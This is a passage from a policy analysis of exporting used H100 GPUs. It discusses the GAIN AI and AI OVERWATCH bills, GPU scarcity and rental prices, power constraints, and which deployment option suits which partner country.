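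US policy is also inconsistent. IFP recommends that the exports programme give priority to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, but the Bureau of Industry and Security put two of the three on its new licence list in November. One part of the Commerce Department is offering AI packages while another calls Brazil a diversion risk.

The problem is different in the Gulf, where Qatar's national company may receive ten times as many chips as the example shipment contains, and Saudi Arabia's Humain already has permission to buy far more powerful ones. A Saudi official would probably ask why the country should take older American GPUs.

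### What exports cost American users

Some members of Congress think American customers should come first. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported it, arguing that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything.

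Reports differ on which countries the GAIN AI Act covered. Tom's Hardware described a draft that gave American buyers priority even over allies such as Britain. The text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) is narrower, giving Americans a right of first refusal only on sales to arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern". Countries of concern are those that US intelligence believes host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* puts the number of countries of concern at about two dozen, including China.

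That text would not have given Americans first refusal on most sales to partner countries. Its licence requirement did not cover India, which is in one of the country groups it excluded. Saudi Arabia and Indonesia would have needed licences, but first refusal would have applied only if US intelligence had put them in the category of concern. The bill also included a non-binding statement of Congress's opinion that the United States should refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including every H100.

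Where first refusal applied, it would have covered old chips as well as new ones. The bill counted both the A100 and the H100 as advanced chips, and the duty applied to whoever sought the licence, whether or not they made the chip. A cloud company selling used H100s to a country of concern would have had to publish its price and quantity, give Americans at least 15 business days to request the chips, and give priority to any who did.

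The Senate passed the measure in October 2025, but Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported in December that it had lost support. Congress then dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing, according to Faisal. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the measure's core principles still went into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which requires exporters to show that American orders will not suffer.

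Banks's newer bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to certify much the same thing to Congress before licensing weaker AI chips for countries of concern. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to those countries for at least 18 months. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, to this year's defence bill, but not the GAIN AI Act. None of the three bills they agreed to add would give Americans first refusal on a shipment of 10,000 used H100s to Mumbai.

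Carson's claim depends on whether chips are scarce. In July 2025 Kratsios said that America had more than enough chips for the next couple of years, and Howell cites this as evidence that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. A year later, however, newer chips were scarce. 정 reported in September 2026 that an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200. Since a B200 does about four to six times as much work, customers were probably renting H100s because they were available.

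The market may then have turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at the end of November. But EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300. The loss of Chinese tenants in Asia may explain the difference, since it would affect the newest chips first. A few weeks of mixed prices are not enough to show that the shortage is over.

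Carson's claim is in one way more literally true of used chips than of new ones. Nvidia may be able to order more new chips if foreign demand grows, but exporting an H100 that an American is renting immediately leaves the country with one fewer working chip.

But the export also frees the electricity that the chips were using. That electricity would run about 8,000 B200s, which together have 4.5 times the shipment's output on the small model. If the American owner has those B200s ready, American users end up with far more computing power than before. Even if the hall stood empty for a month, the new GPUs would make up the lost output in about nine days. If the owner cannot get B200s, or the hall cannot cool them, American users lose 10,000 H100s.

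So how much the United States loses by exporting old GPUs depends mainly on whether it has new GPUs that lack power. Exports work best when American data centres have more new chips than they can power and the partner has spare electricity.

The alternative is to reuse the H100s in the United States, as the Fierce Network proposal for a national clearinghouse would do. A hundred universities could each receive 100 of them. This would need no export licence and would help some of the researchers and start-ups that the GAIN AI Act was meant to protect. The chips could still be smuggled, as the charges against Earthmade's owner in California suggest. They would also use scarce American power inefficiently, unless the universities put them in old air-cooled rooms that could not take the newest machines.

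A seller could adopt the useful part of the GAIN AI Act without waiting for Congress, by advertising the H100s to American buyers for three weeks, at the same price and in small lots, before signing an export contract. If nobody wanted them, the seller would have good evidence that the export deprived no American buyer. The advertisement would cost very little, because the seller could keep renting out the chips in the meantime.

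### Which facts would favour each option

- **Used GPUs sold outright** are the best choice if the partner insists on ownership, an established operator has power and paying customers ready, and new GPUs are unavailable or much more expensive for the same output. The American owner should also have newer chips to put in their place.
- **Used GPUs run by a US company** suit a partner whose laws keep data in the country but whose local operators have little experience. They are easiest to arrange in Indonesia, where an American company needs no country licence for its own site.
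- **New GPUs** are best for a partner that has money but little spare power, provided that Nvidia will deliver. That describes a Saudi operator better than most.
- **Access from the United States** is best if demand is uncertain, the law allows data to leave, and the partner can live with the risk of being cut off. It is also the natural choice for a country that wants the strongest closed models, which their developers may refuse to put on foreign servers.
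- **Chinese chips** would attract a partner if American supply were blocked and Huawei could actually deliver, perhaps with cheap finance or network equipment. **Chinese models** need no such conditions and could be the best free option on any of the hardware above.
- **Reuse in America** is best if customers at home will pay for the H100s and the power they use could not run anything better.

Demand is the hardest of these facts to establish in advance, but a government can test it cheaply by renting GPUs. Renting 500 H100s in the United States for six months would cost about $6 million, 3% of the price of the example shipment. The government could then charge users an unsubsidised price. If few people paid, it would have avoided a $200 million mistake. If users took up all the capacity, it would know how many GPUs to buy and could show a lender that people would pay for them.
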